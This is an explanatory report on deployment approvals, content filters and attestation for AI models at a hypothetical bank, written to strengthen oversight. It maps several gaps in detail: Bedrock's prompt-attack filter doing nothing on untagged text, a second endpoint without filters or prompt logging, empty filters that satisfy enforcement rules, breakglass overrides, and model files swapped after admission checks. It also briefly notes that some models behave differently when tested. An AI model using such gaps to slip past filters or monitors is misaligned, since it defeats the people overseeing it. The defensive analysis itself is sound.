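| Product | If nobody configures approvals | Who can change this | What can override or avoid a check | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | No login | Whoever runs the server | Anyone with edit access can change a version's stage or tags | None described in the login manual |
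| SageMaker | Registry versions need "approved" status, but stored files can be deployed without it | Cloud administrator | Approving a rejected version, or deploying from storage | History of approvals and stage changes |
| Databricks | No deployment job, so no approval step | The model's owner or manager, who connects the job | Setting the tag by hand, or disconnecting the job | Activity log of job runs |
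| DataRobot | No approval step | Administrator with permission to manage policies | Pausing or deleting a policy, or giving a model a low importance level | Events that triggered a policy |
| GitHub | No required reviewers | Project administrator | Administrator bypass, unless the company forbids it | None described with the deployment rules |

The vendor sets the defaults and decides which rules customers can write. The bank cannot require in one rule that SageMaker models come from approved entries, because AWS provides no condition for it. A vendor can also change a product after customers have built controls on it. GitHub added the administrator bypass in March 2023, so a company that had relied on the rules applying to everyone needed to notice the change and find out whether it could forbid bypassing.

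Platform administrators have the most power in daily use. They turn on logins, decide who can deploy, and choose the reviewers, and they can usually undo all of this. A second person should therefore approve changes to the gate's settings, as with releases, and the bank should keep the log where the administrator cannot edit it. In a small company the administrator may also have trained the model, and then most of these controls depend on one person's judgement.

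Model owners can have more influence than their title suggests. In Databricks they can disconnect the job, in MLflow whoever creates a model entry becomes its manager, and in DataRobot the person who deploys a model sets its importance level. These people often have deadlines to meet. A regulator would need to see a bank's actual settings and a list of everyone who can change them, because knowing only that the bank uses SageMaker or Databricks would reveal little.

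### The case for permissive defaults

Permissive defaults help new customers get started. A data scientist trying MLflow alone on a laptop could not use it if it required a second approver. Vendors also cannot know whether a customer's model will decide on loans or sort holiday photos. Strict defaults could push engineers to stop using the registry, and MLflow's checklist warns of the same danger when a registry requires too many fields.

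Administrators may also need to bypass approval in an emergency. GitHub announced its administrator bypass as "break glass", a common term for emergency access. If the bank's chatbot starts giving customers dangerous advice at night and the only person who can approve a fix is asleep, an administrator can release the fix immediately.

In many emergencies, though, the bank can shut down the endpoint or go back to an earlier approved version instead of releasing an unapproved model. An override is useful when every approved version has the same fault, or when the gate has broken down. These cases justify letting a few named people override the gate, with a written reason and a review the next day, but they are a weak argument for giving that power to every administrator of every environment from the start.

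The need to attract new users explains why a first experiment needs no approver, but it doesn't justify every default. MLflow could create a different administrator password for each server without becoming much harder to install. The need for new users is also a weaker justification once a customer has indicated that a model matters. SageMaker offers a ready-made stage called "Production", and DataRobot asks whether a deployment is critical. Either vendor could require a second approver by default at that point without requiring one for experiments. Some engineers would then choose a lower label to avoid the delay, so someone other than the person deploying the model would have to check the label.

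## What product documentation shows about limits on use

The bank's credit chatbot has a registry entry because the bank trained it, but many other models that bank staff use have no entry. For example, a team that wants to summarise customer complaints can call a model that a cloud provider runs, so there is no model version for the bank to approve. The bank can still control which of these models its staff may call and, to some extent, what they send and receive.

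Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service of this kind, offers models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others, which customers can use without running servers. AWS has added several controls to Bedrock since early 2025 and documents their gaps in some detail.

### Which models may run

Until October 2025, customers had to enable each Bedrock model before anyone could use it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that nearly all models would be available immediately to anyone with ordinary permission to call them. Some companies had used the old settings page as an approval step. According to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, that page no longer exists, and access rules based on its permission have no effect. Ordinary access rules that companies wrote to block models still work, and AWS tells companies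 without such rules to write them.

The bank can write such a rule for one account or for every account in its AWS organisation, the group of accounts it manages together. An organisation-wide rule overrides whatever a local administrator allows. AWS recommends listing the allowed models, because a list of blocked ones goes out of date whenever a new model appears.

AWS's samples also need care, because they can block too little or too much. *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* includes a rule that denies requests to every model except Amazon's and Anthropic's. The rule lists the permissions for ordinary requests but not the one for batch jobs, which a separate sample in the same post blocks. Another AWS sample denies every Bedrock action except on listed models. This covers batch jobs, but as written it also denies actions on anything that isn't a model, including the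 bank's own content filters.

Licence terms are easy to miss because Bedrock accepts them in the background when someone first calls another company's model. AWS says the first call to a model sold through its marketplace needs permission to subscribe, but afterwards other people in the account can use the model without that permission. A bank whose lawyers want to read the terms first therefore has to restrict who may subscribe.

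Microsoft's rule for listed models works in much the same way. Google Cloud also lets an administrator set a list of allowed models for an organisation, folder or project.

A company can limit regions in a similar way, unless it uses a Bedrock option that sends requests to any region with spare capacity. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference* explains that these requests carry the region value "unspecified", which a company with regional rules must permit for the option to work. A company that permits this value can no longer choose where AWS processes those requests.

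### Requiring a content filter

Bedrock's content filters, which AWS calls guardrails, can block hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to override the developer's instructions. They can also block chosen topics or remove personal data. A customer saves each set of settings under an identifier and a version number. At first, a filter applied only to requests that specified it.

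AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (March 2025) introduced an access rule that rejects any request without a particular filter. The rule fails closed, meaning that a request without the filter returns an error instead of an unfiltered answer.

How much this achieves depends on the rule's wording. One of AWS's samples requires a filter but doesn't specify which one, because AWS intends it as a broad rule for many accounts. Turbot, a vendor of cloud security software, points out in *Preventive Security for AWS Bedrock* (2026) that a filter with no content categories switched on would satisfy such a rule. Turbot's own version accepts only filters on an approved list. The bank should list numbered versions of its filters, because nobody can change those. Some samples in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement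 to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) also accept a filter's draft, which anyone with permission to edit the filter could weaken.

An approved filter may check only part of a prompt. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes tags that mark the text to check, so that customers don't pay to check long documents they already trust. The caller decides where the tags go, and AWS acknowledges that a user could deliberately leave harmful text outside them. The filter still checks the model's entire answer.

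According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter for attempts to override instructions does nothing on one common type of request unless the caller has tagged the user's text. A team could set this filter to "high", forget the tags and get no protection from it on those requests, and an auditor who looked only at the filter's settings would not notice.

The access rule also breaks some Bedrock features. Bedrock's agents and document search make several model requests on a user's behalf, and the rule rejects those that don't specify the filter. AWS advises customers to use separate roles without the filter requirement for these features. The rule then wouldn't cover some of the bank's more complex applications, such as an assistant that searches loan documents.

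### A filter imposed by a central account

Since April 2026, Bedrock can add the filter itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes how a central security team can apply a filter of its choice to every account in the organisation without developers having to change their programs. If an account or application also has its own filter, all of them run and the strictest setting applies, so a team can tighten the central filter but not loosen it. This arrangement comes much closer to Anderson's condition that a check must run every time.

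Enforcement of Amazon Bedrock's filters still has exceptions. Each filter belongs to one AWS region, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* says the central team needs a separate one for each region it wants to cover. An administrator can also exclude particular models, and Turbot notes that AWS treats a model as excluded if it is on both the included and excluded lists. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says that filters skip the reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

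The central team also decides whether the filter honours callers' tags. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes two options: "Comprehensive", which checks everything, and "Selective", which trusts the tags. AWS's January 2026 preview manual, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, recommends ignoring tags so that nobody can use them to bypass the filter, but the sample code directly below that recommendation uses the setting that honours them.

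AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect or malformed filter identifier in the central policy makes every Bedrock call fail across the accounts the policy covers. A typing error could stop the bank's complaint summaries and everything else it runs on Bedrock. A regulator might like this fail-closed behaviour, but it gives the bank a strong reason to be cautious about using the control at all. AWS advises starting with a few accounts and checking the resulting policy in each.

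Some correct identifiers also cause errors because central enforcement doesn't support filters that include AWS's logic-based fact checks. Requests also fail if they use a model that doesn't support filters, such as an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. A bank that uses an embedding model to search its loan documents would probably have to exclude it from central enforcement.

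AWS charges for each filter that runs on a request and counts the use towards the quotas of the account that made the request. The filters that the central team chooses therefore use up other departments' quotas, so departments with a lot of traffic have a reason to ask for exclusions.

A company can also set a compulsory filter for a single account, but someone with enough rights in that account may be able to remove it. Turbot sells software that monitors for such removals, and in Turbot's own test it restored a deleted setting after about 30 seconds.

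None of this makes the filter more accurate. AWS advertises that its filters block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. At that maximum, 12 of every 100 harmful items get through, and "up to" doesn't set a minimum. The year before, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* used the same number for "accuracy", which normally also counts harmless items that a filter correctly lets through. A bank would need to test the filter on its own customers' messages to know what it catches.

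### Bedrock's second address

Bedrock accepts model requests at two web addresses, and AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* shows that filters are available on bedrock-runtime but not on bedrock-mantle. AWS nevertheless describes the central filter as covering every model request. It introduced bedrock-mantle in December 2025, partly so that customers could move programs written for OpenAI's service to Bedrock with few changes.

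Requests to the second address may also leave less evidence. Bedrock can log prompts and answers, but this logging is off by default. According to an accepted answer on AWS re:Post, a support forum, the log did not include requests sent to bedrock-mantle. AWS's general activity log should still show that somebody made a call.

A developer could easily have ended up on bedrock-mantle by following AWS's instructions. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* records that in August 2026 AWS switched the sample code for 49 models from bedrock-mantle to bedrock-runtime. AWS now recommends bedrock-runtime for new applications. Existing programs can stay on bedrock-mantle, and a few features, such as built-in web search, work only on that address.

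AWS's *Making inference requests* shows that the second address has its own permission, so the bank can close this route by withholding that permission. But somebody has to know the permission exists, because a rule that names only the older Bedrock permissions doesn't include it. Schneider's warning about covering every way a program can send a message applies here, and AWS similarly advises checking access rules whenever it adds new kinds of request.

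### Microsoft's defaults

The models Microsoft sells through Azure, its cloud service, come with a content filter already on. Microsoft's *Content filtering with Azure AI Studio* describes the default setting, which blocks prompts and answers rated medium or high in severity in four categories of harm.

Any customer can adjust the severity thresholds, but Microsoft must approve turning the filter partly or completely off. Only customers with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible programme, can apply for that approval. The bank's most senior administrator therefore can't remove the filter alone. This in effect separates duties between two companies, something none of the approval settings in MLflow, SageMaker or GitHub does.

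Microsoft does turn some applicants down. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, forum user nonplasmic (2025) complained that the filters were too strict and that Microsoft had refused a request to remove them. One complaint can't show how often Microsoft refuses requests, or whether it looks closely at the ones it grants.

Microsoft also monitors for abuse across many requests, which can reveal misuse that no single request would. It uses algorithms to look for patterns, such as how often and how severely a customer's traffic triggers the filters, and authorised employees may then read the flagged content. Eligible customers can apply to change the monitoring, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. A bank has good reason not to let another company's staff read its customers' messages, so some of the most sensitive uses may get the weakest monitoring.

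Microsoft's approach looks better for a regulator who wants a minimum level of protection at small companies. AWS's central filter can be stricter, but it protects only customers who set it up, and a small firm may have nobody assigned to do that. Microsoft's filter also has limits, including the gap for customers' own models on one of Microsoft's gateways.

### Gateways and volume limits

A bank that uses both AWS and Microsoft can route all its requests through an AI gateway and apply one set of rules. Several gateways can call Bedrock's filters, but their defaults differ. Agentgateway rejects flagged content by default, though users can choose to record it and pass it on. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* suggests running new rules in detection-only mode before enforcing them. Redpanda recommends creating a new filter disabled so that someone can review it first. This is a sensible way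 to avoid false alarms, but the filter stays off until somebody remembers to switch it on. Redpanda does not let users enable an empty filter, a mistake that AWS's broad access rule would allow.

The bank also has to decide what happens when the filtering service is down. API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* refers users to both fail-open and fail-closed handling. An unfiltered answer may be better than none for a chatbot that explains opening hours, but it is harder to defend for one that discusses debts.

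Volume limits usually count requests per minute or tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for Service Quotas* describes separate quotas for input and output tokens on each model. AWS sets these quotas to share capacity among customers, who can ask for more. A company can set lower limits at its own gateway. The gateway can count a prompt's tokens before forwarding it, but the length of the answer isn't known yet, so the gateway must either reserve enough tokens for the maximum length or let the last request go over the limit.

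These limits can contain the damage from a faulty program or a stolen password, but they do little to stop a prohibited use that needs only modest volume. Suppose the bank allows a team 100,000 tokens a minute, and assessing one loan application takes 2,000. The team could assess 50 applications a minute, or 72,000 a day, without exceeding the limit. A cap low enough to prevent this would also stop the team from summarising complaints.

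### Limits on purpose

A model's name, the region and the number of tokens are available to the program that applies the limits, so it can enforce limits on them exactly. Limits on content categories are harder to enforce because a classifier has to judge the text, which gives the kind of statistical guarantee that Ray described. For a limit on what the model is used for, such as "do not use this model for credit scoring", the relevant facts may not be in the request at all.

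Suppose a bank employee sends a model a customer's income, debts and payment history and asks for a short summary of the risks. The bank might use the summary to train new staff, prepare for a meeting with the customer, or refuse a loan, and the request would be identical in each case. Military targeting raises the same problem, because a list of buildings in a satellite image could help a flood relief team or an air force. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because its only input would still be the request.

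A topic filter for credit decisions would be a poor substitute because it would block customers who ask why the bank refused them a loan and could miss a request that contains only columns of figures.

The usual alternative is to ask customers how they plan to use a model. AWS requires new customers to describe their use case on a form before they can call Anthropic's models. A company can submit the form once from its central account, and the approval extends to all the accounts under it. If a bank described a customer service chatbot, its lending department would have access to the same models. The provider can hold the bank to what it wrote, but the form doesn't restrict individual requests.

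A company can do better by linking purposes to access permissions. The bank could give each approved application its own role, allow that role only certain models, and have someone outside the team check what the application does with the answers. A sample rule from AWS goes further by letting a role use a model only through a particular Bedrock agent. The agent's owner fixes the instructions, the documents and the filter, so its users have much less room to use the model for another purpose. The bank must then control who can edit the agent. New customers would need a different product, because AWS closed that version of its agents to them in July 2026.

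Even with these measures, the software checks only which application is calling. Whether the bank refuses loans based on the answers depends on its lending process, and an auditor would learn more about that from loan files and interviews than from the gateway's log.

### Other accounts and downloaded models

The bank's organisation-wide rules apply only to the AWS accounts it manages. AWS warns that if the caller's identity belongs to an outside account, only the rules on the bank's network connection to Bedrock apply. Bedrock also issues keys that let programs connect without the usual roles. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes a sample rule to stop staff from creating or using these keys.

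None of these controls apply when an employee pastes customer data into a personal chatbot account on a phone. The bank can forbid this and block the websites on its own laptops, but its gateway has no record of the conversation. Similarly, a firm that Microsoft refuses can take its work to a provider with no compulsory filter, although the model there may still refuse some requests.

When a company downloads a model's weights and runs the model itself, as the bank does with its credit chatbot, none of the provider's controls apply. The developer who published the weights doesn't receive the requests, so it can't filter or count them, and it can't cut off a customer as a cloud provider can. AWS's filter checks the text only if the application sends it there as a separate step. The bank can still use its own permissions, deployment gates and gateway on its own computers.

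The developer can still restrict use through its licence. Meta's licences for its Llama models forbid a list of uses, but OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict purpose. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue once somebody discovers a forbidden use, but until then anyone who has the files can keep running the model.

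## What experiments with automated compliance checks found

Vendor manuals explain how to block a release, but not how often a check finds a real problem or how much work the check takes. A few researchers have turned legal and ethical requirements into automated checks, run them on real or simulated systems, and published the results. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports one of the more detailed trials, on two systems companies were already using.

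### Forty-three rules on two company systems

Paul and Nandy wrote 43 pass-or-fail criteria to cover technical duties in the EU's AI Act. A pipeline checks 15 before deployment, mainly on where the data came from and which risks the company has identified. Another 14 apply at the deployment gate, where the pipeline sends the model hostile prompts and compares the answers the model gives to different kinds of customers. The last 14 apply while the system is running and cover human review and logging.

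The criteria are written as policy-as-code, like Microsoft's rule for listed models. The pipeline collects facts about a release, such as a test score or the fingerprint of a document collection, and passes them to Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that evaluates such rules. The pipeline then stores each result under the article of the Act that the rule covers. Some rules test how the system behaves, but others check only that a record exists. One of these passes if the developer of the underlying model has supplied a machine-readable summary of its training data, even if the summary is inaccurate.

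The first system was a chatbot for a regulated advisory service, in the same legal category as credit scoring. It searched 84,000 documents and answered 12,000 questions a day. The automated checks found the same eight problems as a manual audit by a team of lawyers and engineers.

The company regularly rebuilt the collection of documents that the chatbot searched. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the chatbot's hallucination rate (how often it invented facts) from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 test questions. Nobody reassessed the chatbot, whose weights had stayed the same. One of the 43 rules compares the collection's current fingerprint with the one from the last assessment, and it flagged the first rebuild.

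Any edit changes a fingerprint, so this rule cannot distinguish a harmful update from a corrected spelling mistake. It is meant to start a reassessment. In Paul and Nandy's design, minor changes trigger automated tests within four hours, more serious ones also need a human review within 48 hours, and a new capability requires a full reassessment. The bank would need something similar for the loan documents its chatbot uses. The company in the trial had also changed its prompt template three times in eight weeks without a compliance review.

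In tests of the chatbot with 200 hostile prompts, attempts to extract the system prompt succeeded 23% of the time, and attempts to get prohibited advice succeeded 8% of the time. When Paul and Nandy varied only what a question implied about the customer's background, the chatbot changed how it described risks and how strongly it made recommendations. A third of the 42,000 examples used to adapt the model came from a contractor with no documented quality process.

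The company's staff read 50 of the 12,000 daily answers, which the checks flagged as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. The number needed depends on what "detect" means. If 5% of answers are bad, reading 59 random ones gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, so the staff were only nine short. Measuring the share of bad answers to within five percentage points could take almost 400. An auditor would need to know which number the rule calculates before treating a pass as evidence of proper oversight.

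The second system wrote about 3,500 pieces of marketing text a day. The automated checks matched all four findings of a manual audit. The system's safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of claims that were technically true but misleading. The filter would have scored very well at a gate that tested only for open harm.

The chatbot audit took 18 hours with the automated checks and 72 hours by hand. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures that the software had flagged, so most of the time saved came from collecting evidence automatically. The full set of pre-deployment checks added about 45 minutes to each release, 32 of them for the hostile prompts. That delay matters little for a planned release, but a bank that needs to fix a chatbot urgently might skip the checks to avoid it. Paul and Nandy do not report how long it took to write the rules and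 test prompts.

A manual audit is a reasonable standard of comparison, since it is what most companies would otherwise use. But a problem that both the auditors and the software missed would not appear in the results. Paul and Nandy also do not report how many false alarms the reviewers dismissed, or whether they had seen the audit findings when they wrote the rules. If they had, the perfect match would be much weaker evidence. Twelve matches is also a small sample. A method that catches only 78% of problems would still catch all twelve about one time in 20, assuming it catches each one independently.

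The trial also tested only whether the checks find problems, not whether the gate blocks unsafe versions. Both systems were already running, and Paul and Nandy describe no release that the gate stopped. They warn of "misplaced confidence", because a system that passes has met only the criteria that somebody wrote into the pipeline.

### A pass mark based on the provider's own claim

The Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a number, so anyone who writes a gate has to choose one. Paul and Nandy calculate the pass mark as

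pass mark = max(*floor*, *baseline* − *tolerance*)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerance is how far below the baseline the provider will let the system's robustness fall. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or from an official standard once one exists.

Suppose the bank claims that its chatbot resists 95% of hostile prompts and allows a drop of three percentage points, and the floor is 90%. The pass mark is then the larger of 0.90 and 0.95 − 0.03, which is 0.92. A version that scores 0.91 fails. But the bank can get the same version through by claiming less or by allowing a larger drop, as these invented cases show:

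| Claimed baseline | Tolerance | Floor | Pass mark | Version scoring 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.92 | Fails |
| 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Passes |
| 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Passes |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Passes |

A provider that tests carefully and publishes a high score therefore faces a stricter gate than a competitor that has the same model but claims less. If the competitor's claim is low enough, the floor is the only protection its customers have.

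The formula still has an advantage over a fixed minimum because it can catch a system that has become noticeably worse than its provider promised. A low claim may also put off buyers who read the documentation. The pipeline records all three numbers with their sources, so an auditor can ask why a claim fell just before a release. It also checks separately that the pass mark is not below the floor, in case somebody has entered the pass mark by hand.

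Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their thresholds currently rest on expert judgement. This is the weak point, because a company that chooses its own floor can choose an easy one. A regulator could largely solve this problem by setting the floor and a maximum tolerance itself. The formula also needs a measured baseline. The company with the advisory chatbot had never tested it with hostile prompts, so it had no result on which to base a claim. Paul and Nandy report that the chatbot failed the threshold, but do not say what the threshold was.

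### A gate for fairness gaps

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, built a gate that blocks deployment of models that predict heart disease if either of two gaps between men and women exceeds a fixed limit of 0.05. The first, the demographic parity difference, is the gap between the shares of men and women that the model predicts to be ill. The second, equalised odds, is the larger of the gap in how often the model correctly flags ill patients and the gap in how often it wrongly flags healthy ones.

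On a dataset of 303 patients, the first model had a demographic parity difference of 0.31, far above the limit. Hossain and colleagues retrained it, giving more weight to patients whose sex was rarer among people with the same diagnosis. The difference fell to 0.04, and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. On a larger dataset of 70,000 records, three types of model met both limits without this correction. The fairness check took 41 seconds, so computing time is not a good reason to omit it.

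The first result is fragile because the dataset is small. The gate validates on a fifth of the records, about 61 patients. If a third of those were women, changing the prediction for one woman would move the women's rate by about five percentage points, which is the entire permitted gap. The results on 70,000 records are much steadier.

The choice of measure also matters a great deal. Before the correction, the model had an error gap of 0.00, so it was equally good at identifying ill men and ill women, and equally likely to flag healthy ones. When error rates are equal, the gap in predictions is

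(*true positive rate* − *false positive rate*) × (*difference in disease rates*)

Because the first factor cannot be more than 1, a gap of 0.31 means that the shares of men and women with heart disease in the data differed by at least 31 percentage points. The gate still requires the model to predict illness almost equally often in both groups, and many doctors would object to that. The same gate at a bank could block a credit model whose error rates are equal for two groups, because the groups repay loans at different rates. Whether it should block such a model is a legal and ethical question that the software cannot settle.

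Hossain and colleagues are also inconsistent about the limit. They used 0.10 in their initial audit and 0.05 at the gate, then described a gap of 0.07 in production as compliant, although their summary gives the production gap as 0.05 or less. A company could easily make the same mistake if it sets a limit for release but never decides what to do when a running model exceeds it. The monitoring took place in a 30-day simulation, not in a hospital.

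Paul and Nandy's fairness test instead fails a system if any of eight features of its answers, such as the strength of a recommendation, differs between groups by a statistically significant amount. Small samples rarely produce significant differences, so a company could improve its chances of passing by asking fewer test questions. A company that asked a very large number could fail over a trivial difference. A fixed limit like Hossain and colleagues' avoids both problems, provided that the gate also requires a minimum number of cases.

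### Gates that require complete evidence

To release a model, a bank would usually need several test results, some of which may be missing, out of date or forged. Butt, Iqbal and Arshad proposed a fail-closed design for handling this in *From Policy to Pipeline* (2026). Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde describe the design in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026). The pipeline evaluates rules at five stages: data preparation, training, validation, release and operation. A model version moves on only if all the evidence required at that stage satisfies the rules, and the pipeline keeps signed records of the evidence. A version trained on unapproved data would stop early, before the bank had spent weeks testing it and had a strong reason to release it. Nirujan and colleagues don't report how many bad releases the design stopped or how many good ones it delayed, so their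 account supports the design's logic but doesn't show how effective it is.

Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026), in *Audit-as-code*, describe a release gate meant to stop a good score in one area from hiding a bad one in another. The gate returns "pass", "warn" or "block". It sets separate minimum scores for how well a company can trace a model's history and how well it can explain the model's decisions, and the minimums rise with risk. Some failures, such as a leak of personal data, block a release regardless of other scores. The researchers tested the gate largely on an artificial collection of AI systems and call it a proof of concept.

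*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) compared three gates on the same twelve invented releases to measure how much a gate's design matters, using a policy with nine possible checks. The simplest gate releases a model when every check that the pipeline scheduled has passed, which is how many ordinary pipelines work. The second requires a signed, passing record for every mandatory check. The third, called the full gate, also checks each record's age, whether the signer had authority to sign it, and whether it matches the files, rules and intended use of the version awaiting release.

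All three gates released the two legitimate versions and blocked one with an accurately reported test failure, so these cases alone would not have shown any difference between the gates. The other nine attempted releases involved a manipulation or a fault, such as a failing privacy result edited to a pass, or a robustness test signed by the model's own team. The simplest gate blocked one of the nine, the second blocked three, and the full gate blocked eight.

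One of the eight was a high-risk system that a team had submitted as low-risk to avoid some checks. DataRobot's approval policies have a similar weakness when the person who deploys a model chooses its importance level. The full gate makes the risk rating a mandatory check with its own signed record, tied to a description of the system and its use. If the team lowers the rating in the description, the record no longer matches it and the gate blocks the release.

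Mukhopadhyay and Nalla chose the nine scenarios and built the gate, and they assumed that nobody had stolen a signing key or altered the gate's code. Blocking eight of the nine therefore does not mean that the gate would stop 89% of manipulations at a real company.

None of these experiments tested a gate under commercial pressure. No product team had a launch date, no manager could ask for an exception, and no engineer lost anything when a release stopped. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often people would override or bypass a gate. Nirujan and colleagues found the same weakness in the research they reviewed, which included many prototypes but few tests in realistic production. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested, which could cause any of these gates to give the wrong result.

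### Old test results on changed models

Only one fault got past all three gates, and it involved no dishonesty. Running every test after every change takes a lot of computing, so pipelines often reuse earlier results, and typically rerun a test only when something on its list of inputs has changed. In this case, somebody had changed how a fairness test defined its groups, but the definition was not on the list, so the pipeline reused the old result. That result was genuine, correctly signed and recent, but it came from a version of the test that the company no longer used.

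Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool for managing data and pipelines. For each of 38,083 saved changes, they worked out which steps DVC would have rerun. In 3.3% of the changes, DVC would have reused at least one result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. This affected 31% of the projects. Steps that evaluate a model were the most exposed, and a deployment gate relies on the results of those steps.

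Most of these cases were probably harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 of them by hand and confirmed a missing input in 36, but only 14 of the changes seemed likely to alter the result. One of the 14 was a rewritten system prompt for AI agents in a benchmark. The bank could have the same problem if its safety test does not list the chatbot's system prompt as an input, because a pass from before a prompt edit would still count after it.

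Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to rerun 40 affected steps to see whether the results changed. Only three gave usable comparisons, and the result changed in one. Many of the others failed because of missing files or software, so an auditor often could not have repeated a test from the project's own records. The projects include coursework and personal experiments, and most saved changes are not releases, so the rates at banks could be higher or lower.

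The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, a public body, had the same gap in the code it publishes and uses to estimate home values. In January 2024 somebody corrected a line in the script that calculates whether the valuations are even-handed, for example between cheap and expensive homes. The script was not on the tool's list of inputs, so an ordinary run would have kept the old statistics. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found that 83 of 264 changes to the project would have left at least one outdated result in place. In August 2024 the office added the scripts to the list, and the problem did not recur in the next 141 changes. This reconstruction from public code does not show that the office ever relied on a wrong figure.

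When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla automatically added all the code that each step imports to its list of inputs, the share of changes with an outdated result fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of steps that the tool had to rerun rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. They also tried a fail-closed rule that reruns everything whenever an unlisted code or settings file changes. It reached the same 0.4% but reran 54.7% of the steps, and a team that has to wait for about three times as many steps has more reason to switch the rule off. Randomly rerunning 10% of the reused steps and correcting each missing input found this way reduced the number of changes with an outdated result by at most 22%, because new files kept creating new gaps in the input lists.

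## What experiments with signatures and hardware attestation found

The bank's engineers can look up which version of the credit chatbot is running, but a customer or regulator has to take the bank's word that it is the version that passed the tests. Signatures can replace part of that trust with evidence an outsider can check.

### From a fingerprint to a signed test result

Signing a model starts with calculating a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A model usually consists of many files, so the signing software lists each file's location and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. One signature on the manifest then covers every file in it.

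The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software can sign models through Sigstore, an open-source system, so companies don't have to manage long-lived keys. According to *Sentry* (2025), Sigstore checks the signer's identity through an ordinary login and records the identity and signature in a log that anyone verifying the file can consult. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how an outsider could check version 7: they enter the expected signer and login provider, and the software reports whether the signature and files match. Companies can also sign with their own keys, according to OpenSSF.

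A signed model hasn't necessarily passed any test, so the bank also needs a signed test result. The in-toto project, which maintains a common format for signed statements about software, has a template for this. It includes the overall result, the configuration, and lists of tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. The statement should cover

(*hash of the model files*, *hash of the test*, *result*)

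so that nobody can present version 6's pass as version 7's. Admission control can then refuse any version that lacks a valid signature or a passing result for the same fingerprint.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that can allow a model, block it, or, if evidence is missing, quarantine it and record what its supplier must provide. Quarantine still keeps the model out of production, but it gives an engineer something to do other than ask for an override. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

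### Google's emergency override

Binary Authorization, Google Cloud's admission control for container images, can require a signed attestation before an image runs. AlgoSec's *Google Cloud CD Mitigation*, the manual for a security product, describes scanning each new image and removing its attestation if the scan finds a serious risk, so that Google's policy can block later deployments.

Google also provides an override called "breakglass". According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, the person deploying a blocked image adds a label to the request, and the cluster runs the image despite the policy. The steps don't include a second approver. Google logs every use, even when the image would have passed, and the bank can set an alert on the log. On Cloud Run, a Google service that runs containers without a cluster to manage, the person must also enter a written justification.

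Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* shows that the company's security centre reports these deployments as possible attacks, so an engineer who uses the override may have to explain it afterwards. This is better than GitHub's administrator bypass in one respect, because someone can count how often the override is used. But the unapproved image is already running by the time anyone reads the alert.

### Model files that arrive after the check

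*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined the gap left by weights stored outside the image in KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes. KServe can deliver a model in four ways. Two package the model as a container image, so admission control can in principle tie the request to the exact files. With the other two, a helper program downloads the files after the cluster has accepted the request. Someone who had replaced the files in storage could therefore get an unapproved model running even though every admission check had passed.

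Packaging the model as an image also makes restarts faster. The first start of a 140-gigabyte model (about 70 billion parameters) took 76 minutes from an image, against 39 with an ordinary download. But the machine keeps the image, so later starts took about 12 seconds, while the ordinary route downloaded the model again and took 41 minutes. A bank that often starts extra copies of its chatbot would therefore have a reason to choose the more secure route even if it didn't care about signatures. Current checking tools still need custom configuration to find the model's reference in the newer of the two image formats.

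For models that stay in ordinary storage, Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's download program check the hash and signature itself. The program would block the model if either check failed or could not be completed. It would also block a model with no signature, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. Calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time of the 140-gigabyte model, while calculating it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%. Nobody has yet measured how much time checking signatures adds. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in mid-2026.

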